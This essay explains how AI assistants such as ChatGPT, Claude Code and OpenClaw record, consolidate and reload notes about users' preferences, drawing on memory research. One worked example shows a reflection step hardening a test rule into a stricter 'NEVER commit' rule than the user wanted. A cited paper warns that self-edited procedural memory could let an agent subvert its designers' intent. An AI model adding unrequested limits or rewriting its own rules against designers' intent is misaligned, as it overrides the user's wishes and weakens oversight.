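# How AI assistants learn a user's preferences from records of past work

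## How stored notes fit an assistant to one user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and software that passes messages between the user and the model. Many assistants now also keep notes about their users. The software saves these notes as plain text and gives them to the model when the user returns. If this works well, the assistant adapts to the user even though the underlying model is the same one everyone else uses. For example, it formats reports the way she likes and stops suggesting a tool she dislikes.

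### Why every session starts blank

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, and on the text in front of it. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write the model as a probability distribution,

$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

which is the chance of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so only the text to the right of the bar differs from one user to the next.

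This process does not change the model. Sumers and colleagues describe language models as "stateless" because they keep no information from one call to the next. Even within a conversation, the model has access to earlier messages only because the software sends them again with each new one. When a session (one continuous conversation or piece of work) ends, the model can no longer access its contents unless the software has saved some text and loads it next time.

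That text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives its recent models a window of 1 million tokens, about the length of several long novels. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long-term user's conversation history often runs well past the length at which most models work best, so loading all of it would be a poor plan even with a window that large. Assistants therefore use a short memory file, a stored text that the software loads, in whole or in part, into later sessions.

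Sumers and colleagues treat prompting as a series of rewritings of a string. A Wikipedia search turns a question *Q* into *Q O*, where *O* is whatever the search found, and the model then turns *Q O* into *Q O A*, where *A* is its answer. Notes from earlier sessions fit the same scheme. The software puts the notes *M* before the question, turning *Q* into *M Q*, and the model adds *A*. For example, a model asked to describe a code change may well write three paragraphs. Putting the line "this user wants one-line descriptions" before the same request makes a one-line answer much more probable, without changing the model's weights.

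A developer could produce the same habit by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on chosen examples until its weights favour short descriptions. Sumers and colleagues count both methods as learning and observe that storing text is cheaper and quicker. The more important difference is probably that a person can open a note, read it and delete it, whereas it is very hard to find the weights that hold one user's taste in code descriptions. A note can also serve one user without changing the model that other users share.

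A note influences the model less than training does. In its documentation for Claude Code, an assistant for programmers, Anthropic describes loaded notes as context, not as configuration that the software enforces. The model tries to follow the notes but does so less reliably when they are vague, and if two notes conflict, it may follow either one. A user who needs something to happen every time has to write a hook, a command that the software runs regardless of what the model does.

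### The feedback loop

Notes shape the assistant's work, the user reacts to the work, and the reaction ends up in the notes. This cycle is the feedback loop. It has four steps:

1. Act: the assistant carries out a request with its notes in the context window.
2. Record: the assistant or its software writes down what happened, including how the user took it.
3. Consolidate: from time to time a model reviews these raw records and condenses them into a shorter, lasting memory file.
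4. Reload: the next session starts with the new file in the context window.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be the request in session $t$, $M_t$ the memory loaded at its start, $a_t$ the assistant's action and $r_t$ the user's reaction. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t, M_t), \qquad r_t = \rho(a_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, r_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\rho$ is the user, and $U$ covers both recording and consolidation. $\theta$ has no time index because the weights do not change. Cheng and colleagues use a more general form, which maps an observation and the current memory to an action and the next memory. Their "memory" can include the model's parameters, while $M$ here means text only.

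Substituting the second equation into the third gives $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, \rho(a_t))$, where $a_t$ also depends on $M_t$. The old memory therefore affects the new one directly, as the text that the update starts from, and indirectly, by influencing what the assistant does, which limits what the user can react to. A preference that the assistant's behaviour never brings out may never be recorded.

Cheng and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier tests of assistants' memory. In all seven benchmarks they list, the assistant reads a fixed transcript that it had no part in producing, so none of them can measure how the assistant's own choices affect a conversation. In AMemGym, a second language model plays the user. It opens each session with a prepared remark that reveals part of the user's current situation, and the rest of the conversation depends on the assistant's replies.

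Programmers save their work in steps called commits and attach a short message to each. Suppose an assistant with an empty memory file writes a three-paragraph commit message, and the programmer cuts it to one line, saying that nobody reads the rest. The assistant records this in a diary entry, a dated note on what happened in one session or one day. Two similar entries follow that week. At the next consolidation, a model reads all three and adds a line to the memory file: "Prefers one-line commit messages." Moving an item from a diary entry into the lasting file is called promotion. On Monday the software loads the file, the assistant writes a one-line message, and the programmer accepts it without comment.

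Even in this simple example, the three entries would equally have supported the note "prefers brief writing", which would have led the assistant to shorten her design documents too. Her silence on Monday may mean that she is pleased or that she hasn't looked. And because the assistant has stopped writing long messages, she has no occasion to say that one particular change did need explaining.

### Who wrote the record

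Not every item in an assistant's memory comes out of this loop. Some the user simply typed. Here is how the same preference might look in four kinds of record:

| Kind of record | Who words it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | "Commit messages: one line, under 60 characters." |
| Fact saved on request | The assistant, when the user asks it to remember | "User wants one-line commit messages." |
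| Diary entry | The assistant, unprompted | "3 March: wrote three paragraphs, user cut them to one line." |
| User profile | The assistant, from many sessions | "Values brevity." |

Users can write exact instructions because they know what they want. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to write "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly", and to add a line whenever they find themselves repeating a correction from the last session. When a user asks the assistant to remember something ("always use pnpm, not npm", in Anthropic's example), the note also stays close to her words, although the assistant chooses how to file it. Claude Code also saves notes without being asked, under four labels: the user's role and working preferences, feedback, ongoing projects, and pointers to outside information. Feedback includes approaches the user confirmed as well as those she corrected,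 so a single file can contain both what she said and what the assistant inferred about her.

A user profile, a condensed description of someone's preferences, habits and circumstances, is the type of stored note furthest removed from the user's own words. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*, describe a system that starts with a structured file of empty categories. During conversations, a language model fills in demographic details such as name and age, then interests and preferences, and also personality traits and the tone the person seems to like. Westhäußer and colleagues defend this by citing earlier research in which everyday language gave reliable clues to personality and communication style, both of which tend to stay stable. This is a reasonable argument for storing tone, but it is little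 help in judging whether a user still wants the same things from a project that has changed.

Besides the profile, the system keeps the most recent dialogue word for word, writes summaries of the topics covered, and adds a condensed note to a long-term store after every exchange. Each note has a timestamp and links to its five nearest neighbours, which the system updates when it saves the note. In a system like this, a single remark can be stored in several forms at once, some closer to the original than others.

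### Origins in a simulated town

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) worked out the pattern of a raw log, a periodic review and stored conclusions to make characters in a video-game town, Smallville, behave believably. A 2023 version of ChatGPT generated what each of the 25 characters did. Every character had a "memory stream", a log in plain English of what it had perceived and done.

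The log soon outgrew the context window of the time, so the software had to choose which memories to load. It scored each one by

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance},$$

with each quantity scaled to run from 0 to 1 and all three weights set to 1. Recency fell by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the system had last retrieved the memory, which halves it in a little under six days. Because the clock restarts at each retrieval, a memory in regular use tends to stay in use. For importance, the software asked the language model to rate each new memory from 1 to 10; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measured how close a memory was in meaning to the situation at hand, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

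With retrieval alone, the characters could recall events but didn't draw general conclusions from them. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection, the ancestor of today's consolidation. Reflection ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The software showed the model the 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and asked the model to draw general insights, citing the records behind each one. For example, the model used entries about a student's reading and writing to conclude that he was dedicated to his research. The software stored these conclusions in the same log with pointers to their evidence, an early case of provenance (a record of where a stored item came from), and later reflections could build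 on earlier ones.

To find out what each part contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. The complete system scored 29.89 on a rating scale borrowed from multiplayer games. Removing reflection lowered the score to 26.88, and removing planning as well lowered it to 25.64. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 22.95, and a version with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. For example, when the character Maria was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, the version without reflection answered that she did not know what he liked, although the log held many encounters between them. With reflection, she suggested something related to mathematical music composition.

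Inferring Wolfgang's taste from many encounters is much like what an assistant does when it learns a user's preferences. Park and colleagues saw this connection and imagined a system that would learn a person's daily patterns and have coffee brewing on time. But their judges rated how believable the answers were, not whether they were correct or useful. All the versions compared also used memories that the complete system had gathered, so Park and colleagues expect the real differences between them to be larger.

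Some of the failures resemble the commit-message example. The characters rarely invented whole experiences, but they often embellished real ones. One of them, Isabella, was planning a party and accepted nearly every suggestion that others made, including a Shakespeare reading that did not fit her description. Later, when asked a question, she claimed a strong interest in English literature. Other people's wishes had entered her record, and she now presented them as her own. Park and colleagues suspect that this happened because of the training that makes such models polite and cooperative.

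### Sorting the memories

Later in 2023, Sumers and colleagues introduced CoALA, a framework that gives names to the parts of systems like these. It takes its categories from cognitive science through Soar, a much older AI architecture. Working memory holds what matters for the current decision. Long-term memory includes episodic memory for experiences, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for how to act, which in a language model consists of its weights and the code around it. In these terms, a diary entry belongs in episodic memory and a user profile mostly in semantic memory.

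"Write one-line commit messages" is harder to classify because it looks like a fact about the user but works like a rule. Sumers and colleagues class a change to the templates from which software builds its prompts as a change to procedural memory. Adding a note that the software loads into every session arguably amounts to the same thing. If so, an assistant that edits its own memory file is doing something close to rewriting its program. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other stores, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert what its designers intended.

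*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) treats CoALA as the standard reference but also objects that it distinguishes facts from episodes without giving them separate rules for updating. A research finding should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the assistant yesterday should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. Sumers and colleagues had themselves said that changing and deleting memories was understudied.

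Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature still in preview, has a model read an agent's memory and transcripts of past sessions, then write a new version of the memory that merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries. It leaves the old version unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Older ideas also remain in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, still teaches the Smallville design, and the personalization system in *MAPLE* (2026) extracts patterns from a user's past interactions without training the model's weights.

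### Three views and five questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should maintain the record and how much the assistant should use it. Some would leave the record to the assistant, which is present for all the work and can write things down as they happen. Others want the user to review what goes into the lasting file. A third group wants the assistant to use remembered preferences as sparingly as possible, however good the record is. They disagree over five questions: whether accumulated records improve the assistant's work, whether a user's reactions show what the user wants, whether a record stays accurate after many rewritings, whether an assistant with a record of its user's preferences still tells that user the truth, and who can read, change or misuse the record.

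## The case for letting the assistant keep its own record

People who want the assistant to keep the record argue that few users stop in the middle of a task to say "remember this", so an assistant that waits for those words records very little. ChatGPT's first memory feature worked roughly that way. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current system, compares using the earlier feature to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

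Lists also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which becomes false on Sunday. Most users probably won't prune their lists every week, and OpenAI has to plan for hundreds of millions of people over several years.

Many preferences don't show in any single session. OpenAI describes a user whose past travel planning reveals that she likes photographing wildlife, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. She may never have thought of these as preferences to write down. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and its *Memory architecture* describes a similar case from programming. A user opens a dozen sessions in a week, and in three of them the same workaround gets her software to build. No single session gives much reason to record the workaround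 as a lasting fact, but a review of the whole week shows that it recurs.

OpenClaw's designers think memory systems fail mostly because of what gets written, not how the software later searches it, and they cite LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. They argue that a model can't easily judge what will matter next month while answering a request, so they moved most of that judgement into a separate background process.

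These arguments are good reason to expect gaps and errors in a list kept by hand, but they don't show that a model chooses well when it fills the gaps, and the examples come from the products' developers. How well an assistant's own record works depends on what the software keeps and when it makes that choice, and the products differ a good deal on both.

### ChatGPT moves from a list to a background process

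OpenAI launched memory in April 2024 with the feature it now calls saved memories. ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the user asking it to remember a July trip to Singapore. The user could view the memories in a searchable list.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that went through the user's chat history and picked out things worth keeping, whether or not she had asked ChatGPT to remember them. OpenAI kept the saved list as well, because dreaming was not yet good enough to work alone. OpenAI says the combination made ChatGPT much better at personalizing its answers.

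The June 2026 system uses a new version of dreaming, which combines material from many conversations and revises the result as time passes. OpenAI's comparison of the three generations lists no saved memories alongside it. Once a trip ends, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and a request for takeaway food that evening brings up restaurants near the user's home. Without the revision, ChatGPT recommended places that were open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. But the revision is a guess unless the user has mentioned the trip since. If she cancelled in June and never told ChatGPT, an update based only on the date would create a false memory of the trip.

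| System | What ChatGPT wrote | When it wrote | What the user could see and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Separate facts | During a conversation, usually after a cue | A searchable list of saved memories |
| April 2025 | The same list, plus memories drawn from chat history | During conversations and in the background | The list, and a setting for the use of chat history |
| June 2026 | One body of memories drawn from many conversations | In the background, with revisions as time passes | A summary page that she can correct and add to |

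In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what she needs to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a long checklist and leaves her to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from her camera, housing and two flash units, which she had described in earlier chats. It recommends a particular trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will run both flashes automatically. OpenAI also reports better recall of relevant facts in its own tests.

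The summary page lets users read the highlights of what ChatGPT has stored, correct or dismiss details, and tell it which topics to raise and when. But the page summarizes memories that are already summaries of conversations, and users who want to know more about one area have to ask the model. Users who kept a saved list in 2024 had a much poorer record, but they could read each item.

### Claude Code takes notes while it works

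Claude Code writes its notes during the session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the model judges whether information would be useful in a future conversation, and it describes no fixed trigger for saving a note. In some sessions the model saves nothing. It skips anything it could work out from the code, such as where the files are, and anything the user's own instruction file already covers. When it saves something, a message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears on the screen.

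Each note goes into its own file, with a name like `feedback_testing.md`, and gets one line in an index called `MEMORY.md`. At the start of a session the software loads only the index, up to 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first. An index at both limits would average about 125 characters a line, enough for a short sentence. The model opens individual notes later, as needed, so the wording of each index line matters. If a note records that the user wants tests to run against a real database, but its index line is only "feedback on tests", the model may not open the file when it would help.

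The software also measures the index after every change. When the index is close to a limit, the software sends the model a reminder to shorten it by moving detail into the separate files and merging or dropping stale entries. If the index is already too long, the software still saves the change but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the file, because the next session will load nothing past the limit. Since this cleanup happens when the file fills up, an outdated line can stay in a short index for a long time.

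Claude Code keeps separate notes for each code repository and stores them on one machine. Suppose the programmer from the earlier example teaches the assistant to write one-line commit messages in one project. The note stays with that project, so she may have to repeat the correction in the next one. She could put the preference in her personal instruction file, which loads in every project, but then she would be keeping the record herself.

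This feature is on by default, and the user can switch it off for one project or for all of them. The `/memory` command opens the folder of notes so that she can edit or delete them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the transcript it came from. Recent versions add the time of the last change to each note, so the user can see how old the wording is, but not whether the preference still holds.

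Automatic notes address the complaint that users rarely ask the assistant to remember something. They work less well for preferences that become clear only over a dozen sessions, because the model has to detect, while doing other work, that today's correction resembles last week's.

### OpenClaw reviews its diary at night

OpenClaw's developers have published its rules for deciding what to keep. During the day, the assistant adds observations to a diary entry called a daily note. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the software replaces the older part with a summary, but first it silently reminds the model to save anything important to the daily note. OpenClaw also draws on transcripts of conversations with the user, but leaves out those of scheduled jobs and other sessions that ran without the user.

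The review runs at 3 a.m. unless the user changes the time. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* divides it into three phases named after stages of sleep: light, REM and deep.

In the light phase, the software collects recent diary entries, transcripts and data on which notes the assistant has looked up. It removes duplicates and sets aside lines that might be worth keeping permanently. The REM phase looks for recurring themes in this material and writes short reflections on them. Neither phase can change `MEMORY.md`, OpenClaw's lasting memory file. But a line that comes up in either phase gets a small bonus in the ranking that follows, and the bonus fades with time.

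The deep phase handles promotion. Before any model processes the candidates, the software scores them by a formula and applies three thresholds. By default, a line needs a score of at least 0.75, at least three recalls, and at least three distinct queries, according to OpenClaw's *Memory*, a guide to the assistant's commands. A recall is roughly a time when a search of the assistant's memory returned the line, although the ranking also draws on the nightly passes through the diary. The software then rereads the diary entry and skips any line that is no longer there, so a user who deletes a remark in the evening won't find it in her memory file the next morning.

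The software removes anything that came from web pages or other untrusted sources, then sends the surviving candidates and the current `MEMORY.md` to a language model. The model has no tools. For each candidate, it decides whether to add the line, merge it with an existing entry or let it replace an older one, and it returns only these decisions. The software then builds the file from the wording in the diary, keeping at most about 160 tokens of each passage and a reference to the lines it came from. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, by contrast, a model writes the new memory itself.

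OpenClaw rejects the model's plan if it has the wrong format, omits a source reference, would make the file too large or would discard too many existing entries. It then tries to add the new lines at the end of the file. Before a rewrite, OpenClaw stores the old version, and afterwards it records how many entries it added, merged and replaced in `DREAMS.md`. The same file contains a "Dream Diary", a short narrative of each night's work for people to read. OpenClaw does not use the diary as a source for later promotions.

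A user can preview the ranking without changing anything, or ask for the score of a single line. OpenClaw's designers can fairly say that the record their assistant keeps is not secret. The settings have also changed quickly. In the July 2026 edition of the same command guide, OpenClaw's *Memory*, the nightly review was off by default and required a score of 0.8. By November it was on by default, with the lower threshold.

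### What thinking ahead can save

OpenClaw cites *Sleep-time Compute* by Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) for the idea of processing text before anyone asks about it. Several of the researchers work at Letta, which makes software for AI agents with memory.

A model usually receives some background and a question together, and then reasons while the user waits. Lin and colleagues split this work in two. While the user is away, the model reads the background $c$, tries to anticipate what she might ask, and writes an expanded version $c'$ that includes its conclusions. When the question $q$ arrives, the model works out the answer $a$ from $c'$ with a smaller budget $b$ for reasoning:

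$$S(c) \rightarrow c', \qquad T_b(q, c') \rightarrow a.$$

To test this, they took school word problems from the GSM-Symbolic set and harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and separated the background of each problem from its final question. Suppose the background says that a bakery made 48 rolls and sold a third of them by noon. Before seeing the question, the model can work out that 16 rolls were sold and 32 remain, so it has already done most of the work if the question is how many are left.

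On both sets, the model needed about a fifth of the reasoning at answer time to reach the same accuracy. More work in advance raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems. When Lin and colleagues asked ten questions about the same background, so that all ten could use the same preparation, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming a token costs ten times as much while the user is waiting as it does beforehand. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background.

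That is decent evidence for doing the work at night, particularly for an assistant whose user makes similar requests every day, but weaker evidence for letting a model decide what the user wants. The backgrounds in these tests were short and correct, and every question had one right answer, whereas a diary may be long, partly wrong and open to several readings. OpenClaw also adopts only part of the method. The gain in the experiments came from new text that the model wrote in advance, and OpenClaw doesn't let the model write new text for `MEMORY.md`. The closest equivalent is the reflections from the REM phase, which affect that file only through the small bonus in the ranking.

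### What the ranking favours

The score is a weighted sum of six signals. The weights below are OpenClaw's, and the values in the last two columns are invented. The habit, which has come up in many sessions, is that the programmer cuts commit messages to one line. The other preference, which she mentioned once, yesterday, is never to release software on a Friday.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Habit seen often | Preference voiced once |
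|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the line matched the searches that found it | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Frequency | How many signals the line has collected | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Query diversity | How many different searches found it | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Multi-day recurrence | How strongly it recurs on different days | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conceptual richness | How many topic tags it carries for its length | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

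Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives, for the habit,

$$0.240 + 0.216 + 0.090 + 0.105 + 0.080 + 0.018 = 0.749,$$

and for the preference she voiced once,

$$0.270 + 0.024 + 0.015 + 0.150 + 0 + 0.030 = 0.489.$$

The habit scores 0.749, just below the threshold of 0.75. It would probably still pass in practice, because a line that comes up this often has likely earned a bonus in the light or REM phase. Under the July 2026 threshold, it would have fallen short by 0.051.

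The Friday rule has no such chance. It beats the habit on relevance, recency and conceptual richness, but its combined lead on these is only 0.087, while the habit gains 0.347 from the three signals that reward repetition. Even with perfect relevance and richness, the Friday rule would score only 0.549. It would also fail the requirements for three recalls and three distinct queries, whatever its score.

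OpenClaw's designers intend a memory to be kept only if it repeatedly proves useful, however confidently someone wrote it down. This is sensible because people say many things once that they don't mean as rules. A user who writes "keep it short, I'm on a train" would be annoyed to get short answers for the next year. An unnecessary line in `MEMORY.md` can affect every later session, while a missing one often means only that she has to repeat a request.

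But people also say something once because they expect once to be enough. OpenAI's standard for ChatGPT is that a user tells it something once and it carries the information into later chats. A food allergy or a ban on Friday releases may come up once in six months and matter more than a hundred commit messages. Park and colleagues partly addressed this in their simulated town by having a model rate the importance of every memory. OpenClaw's formula has no importance term. The software gives an entry an importance value from 1 to 10 only after promoting it.

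The ranking could also undervalue preferences that the assistant doesn't need to look up. "Use British spelling" applies to almost every document, yet an assistant may never search its memory for the user's spelling preference. Facts about a server or a project are more likely to come up in three different searches. The nightly passes through the diary also contribute signals, which should reduce this problem, though it is hard to say by how much.

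The Friday rule stays in the diary. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software loads the diary entries for today and yesterday when the user starts a new session with a reset command. Once the entry is older than that, the assistant mostly has to search for the rule, and older entries rank lower because their weight in searches halves every 30 days. If the user asks for a release on a Friday in December, the assistant will find the rule only if something prompts it to look.

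### Direct requests and the preferences file

OpenClaw's designers say that information can enter the lasting files through the nightly review or at the user's direct request. If a user says "remember that I never release on Fridays", the assistant can write the rule down at once, without ranking it or waiting for it to be recalled three times.

OpenClaw handles requests about future actions in two other ways. "Remind me Friday" becomes a scheduled job. "When the release comes up, mention the changelog" goes into a database with trigger words. By default, that reminder appears at most three times, at least 24 hours apart, and expires after 90 days. The software checks for the trigger words because OpenClaw's designers don't trust a model to remember an intention buried in a long text.

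These routes work well for a user who knows to ask. The case for automatic records began with the observation that most users don't, yet OpenClaw's design still relies on users to ask when they mention something important only once. ChatGPT and Claude Code leave more to the model's judgement, so either might keep the Friday rule after a single mention. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a formula that would let a user check in advance whether the rule will be kept.

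OpenClaw keeps stable preferences in a separate file, `USER.md`, which it loads along with `MEMORY.md` at the start of a session. OpenClaw's *User model* specifies that each entry is an instruction to the assistant beginning with a word such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". A line above the entry gives the date of the observation and a status, either active or superseded. In OpenClaw's example, an entry from 10 May 2026 asks for detailed explanations of every code change. By 27 July the user wants concise summaries, so the assistant marks the May entry as superseded and adds the new instruction beside it. The designers chose instructions over descriptions because of PrefEval, a benchmark in which models followed a user's preferences less reliably as conversations grew longer. They hope a direct instruction will be harder to overlook than a description of what the user once said.

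OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether to date orders. Its *USER template*, a blank version of the file, uses the dated format, but the overview recommends writing orders without a date or status and keeping the history in the diary. Either way, only one order on a given subject should be active.

The file can hold 4,000 characters, and the user can lower that limit but not raise it. This leaves room for about 35 preferences the length of OpenClaw's sample entry. When the file fills up, OpenClaw advises first removing superseded entries, then moving to `MEMORY.md` any facts that don't change how the assistant should help.

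In October 2026, OpenClaw's designers still said the nightly review wrote to both files. According to the November documentation, it promotes lines only into `MEMORY.md`, so the commit-message habit would end up there, among facts and decisions. An order gets into `USER.md` when the user edits the file, when she asks the assistant to add something, or when the assistant decides to write it during a session. The published thresholds therefore don't apply to the file that contains most of the user's standing preferences.

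## The case for notes that the user reviews

OpenClaw uses thresholds to keep bad lines out of a file that loads into every session. People who favour review would have the user do this instead. Their main argument is that a poor rule affects every session until someone finds it, whereas a poor answer spoils only one piece of work and the user usually notices. A poor rule is harder to notice because each bad result can look like an ordinary model error.

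Rules can also affect the checks meant to catch mistakes. In Every's *Transcript* of an interview with two of Claude Code's creators, the engineer Boris Cherny describes a code review by several copies of the model. One copy checks the new code against `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. If the file contained a mistaken rule, the assistant would probably write bad code and the reviewing copy would probably approve it.

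A rough calculation shows when reading a new rule is worth the trouble. Let $p$ be the chance that the rule is wrong, $q$ the chance that the user spots the error, $n$ the number of sessions it would otherwise affect, $h$ the minutes it would cost her in each, and $c$ the minutes it takes to read. On average, reading it saves time if

$$p\,q\,n\,h > c.$$

Suppose one rule in ten is wrong, she catches four out of five of the wrong ones, and a wrong rule wastes a minute of her time in each of 40 sessions. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 40 × 1 = 3.2 minutes, while reading the rule takes perhaps 15 seconds. For a note that affects only one session, the left side is about five seconds, so the check isn't worth making. These numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on $n$, which is large for anything in a file that always loads.

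The user also knows whether she meant a remark as a rule, which a transcript often doesn't show. Cat Wu, Claude Code's product lead, gave Every the example of someone who asks for a pink button but doesn't want all later buttons to be pink. A model can wait to see whether the request recurs, but the user can say the first time whether it is a rule. She can also keep a rule she has mentioned only once, such as the ban on Friday releases that OpenClaw's ranking would have left in the diary.

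### Files the user writes

Users who write every rule themselves do not need a separate review. The French technology site betanews.fr recommends that users list their preferences in a document of 50 to 200 words and paste it in at the start of a conversation. The document works with any assistant and takes less than a minute to read. The site warns that automatic notes can accumulate contradictions, such as "Jean likes Python" followed by "Jean prefers JavaScript".

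Cherny's team divides the work differently. Cherny decides which lessons deserve a rule, and Claude writes them down. When he sees a mistake in a proposed code change, he tells Claude to add a line to `CLAUDE.md` so that it won't happen again. For conventions that the team has to enforce often, he has Claude write a test or a lint rule, an automatic check on how code is written. Like hooks, these checks run whatever the model does.

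Cherny links this habit to the experience of the team's new manager, who contributed code on her first day after about ten years without programming. This is one case, and a capable model would have helped her a good deal even with an empty file.

A file like this still misses the corrections that nobody thinks to write down.

### How Claude Diary finds patterns

In the same interview, which Every released in October 2025 as *Inside Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It*, Wu described one way to catch such corrections. She said some people at Anthropic have Claude Code write a diary entry for every task, covering what it tried and why something didn't work. Agents then review the entries and condense them into observations. She gave no figures and called the practice an emerging pattern that Anthropic might turn into a product.

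Within weeks, Lance Martin released the idea as a Claude Code plugin called *Claude Diary*. He credits the interview and Park and colleagues' simulated town. The diary entries correspond to the characters' logs, and the conclusions go into `CLAUDE.md`.

The `/diary` command has the model review the session and write an entry under eight headings: the task, the work done, design decisions, user preferences, feedback from code review, difficulties, solutions and patterns in the code. Martin instructs the model to include specific facts, the reasons behind decisions, failures as well as successes, and every preference the user expressed, particularly about commits and testing. The model saves the entry in a file named with the date and session number.

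The user can run the command at any time. A hook also runs it just before Claude Code summarizes the older part of a long conversation, which Martin expects to happen in sessions of 200 messages or more. A ten-minute session therefore leaves no entry unless she asks for one, even if she made an important correction in it.

A second command, `/reflect`, has the model read many entries together. The model skips entries listed in `processed.log`, which it has already analysed, and looks for things that recur in the rest. Two occurrences count as a pattern and three as a strong pattern. It gives priority to entries in which the assistant broke a rule already in `CLAUDE.md`, because those rules may need stronger wording. Each new rule must be a single line phrased as an instruction.

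Skipping old entries could hide a pattern that emerges slowly. If a preference comes up once in March's batch and once in April's, neither batch reaches the threshold of two. The user can avoid this by setting the command to include all entries, and she can also restrict it to one project, topic or date range.

Martin has the user start the reflection. One of his ideas for a later version is to start it automatically after a certain number of entries, which he says would reduce manual work "while preserving user control". He seems to regard the choice of when to reflect as part of that control. That control matters more because he also lists separate rules for each project as future work, so for now a habit from one project could become a rule in all of them.

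Descriptions of the plugin differ on whether the user sees a rule before it takes effect. Its directory listing includes a command for reviewing what the plugin has learned before anything reaches `CLAUDE.md`. Martin's instructions mention no such command and describe the update as automatic. Claude Code has a permission system for changes to files, so a user who hasn't switched on automatic acceptance may see the new rule anyway. Otherwise she has to open the file afterwards to see it. SkillsMP, a catalogue of add-ons for coding assistants, lists a similar but more cautious tool, which requires a pattern to occur three times and saves its conclusions in a separate folder for the user to review.

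### From three entries to a rule

Suppose a programmer's diary contains these invented entries:

| Date | Diary entry |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Changed the refund code and ran all the tests. User stopped the run and asked for the refund tests only. |
| 6 May | Fixed a date format and ran all the tests. User asked for the date tests first, because the full run takes nine minutes. |
| 11 May | Ran the invoice tests, which passed. User asked for the full run before the commit. |

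If she runs `/reflect` on the evening of 6 May, the first two entries are enough for a pattern, and the model might write, "Run only the tests for the code you changed." This fits both entries but is wrong, because she also wants a full run before each commit and hasn't yet had a reason to say so. If she reads the line, she can add the missing half in a few seconds. Otherwise, the assistant may stop doing full runs, and she may find out only when something breaks.

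With all three entries, the model has enough to write a better rule: "Run the tests for the changed code first, then all tests before committing." Three days later the diary gains a fourth entry:

> 14 May: The assistant changed the invoice layout, ran the invoice tests and committed the change. A tax test failed afterwards. The user said it should have run all the tests first.

Because the assistant broke a rule that was in the file, the model looks at that rule first at the next reflection and proposes firmer wording: "NEVER commit until all tests pass. While editing, run only the tests for the changed code."

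The new version will be harder to overlook, but it is stricter than what the programmer asked for. She wanted a full test run before the commit, and the rule now forbids committing if any test fails. That could stop her from saving unfinished work at the end of the day. She might limit the rule to finished work, or replace it with a hook that runs the tests before every commit and lets her decide whether to go ahead.

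The assistant can also break a rule because the user has changed her mind. If she had been in a hurry on 14 May and told it to skip the full run, a carelessly written entry might look much the same. A model that strengthens a rule's wording after every breach will sometimes reinforce one the user has begun to abandon, and the user is best placed to notice.

### Small files and a list of pending changes

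Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, keeps its notes short enough to check in one sitting. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two files. `MEMORY.md` holds up to 2,200 characters about the user's computer, her projects and lessons from past work, and `USER.md` holds up to 1,375 characters about her preferences and habits. When full, the two files total about 600 words, or three minutes of reading. The index of Claude Code's automatic notes can be seven times as long, not counting the notes it points to.

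When the file is full, the software returns an error that lists the current entries and gives the number of characters the model has to free. The model then has to remove or shorten old entries in the same step that adds the new one. The limit keeps the file readable, but every addition to a full file requires cutting old text, and by default the model chooses what to cut.

By default, the model also saves whatever it predicts will be useful, while it works and in a background review after it has answered. The user sees a brief notice, or the new text itself if she chooses a more detailed setting. The software loads the files only when a session starts, so an entry has no effect if she deletes it before the next session.

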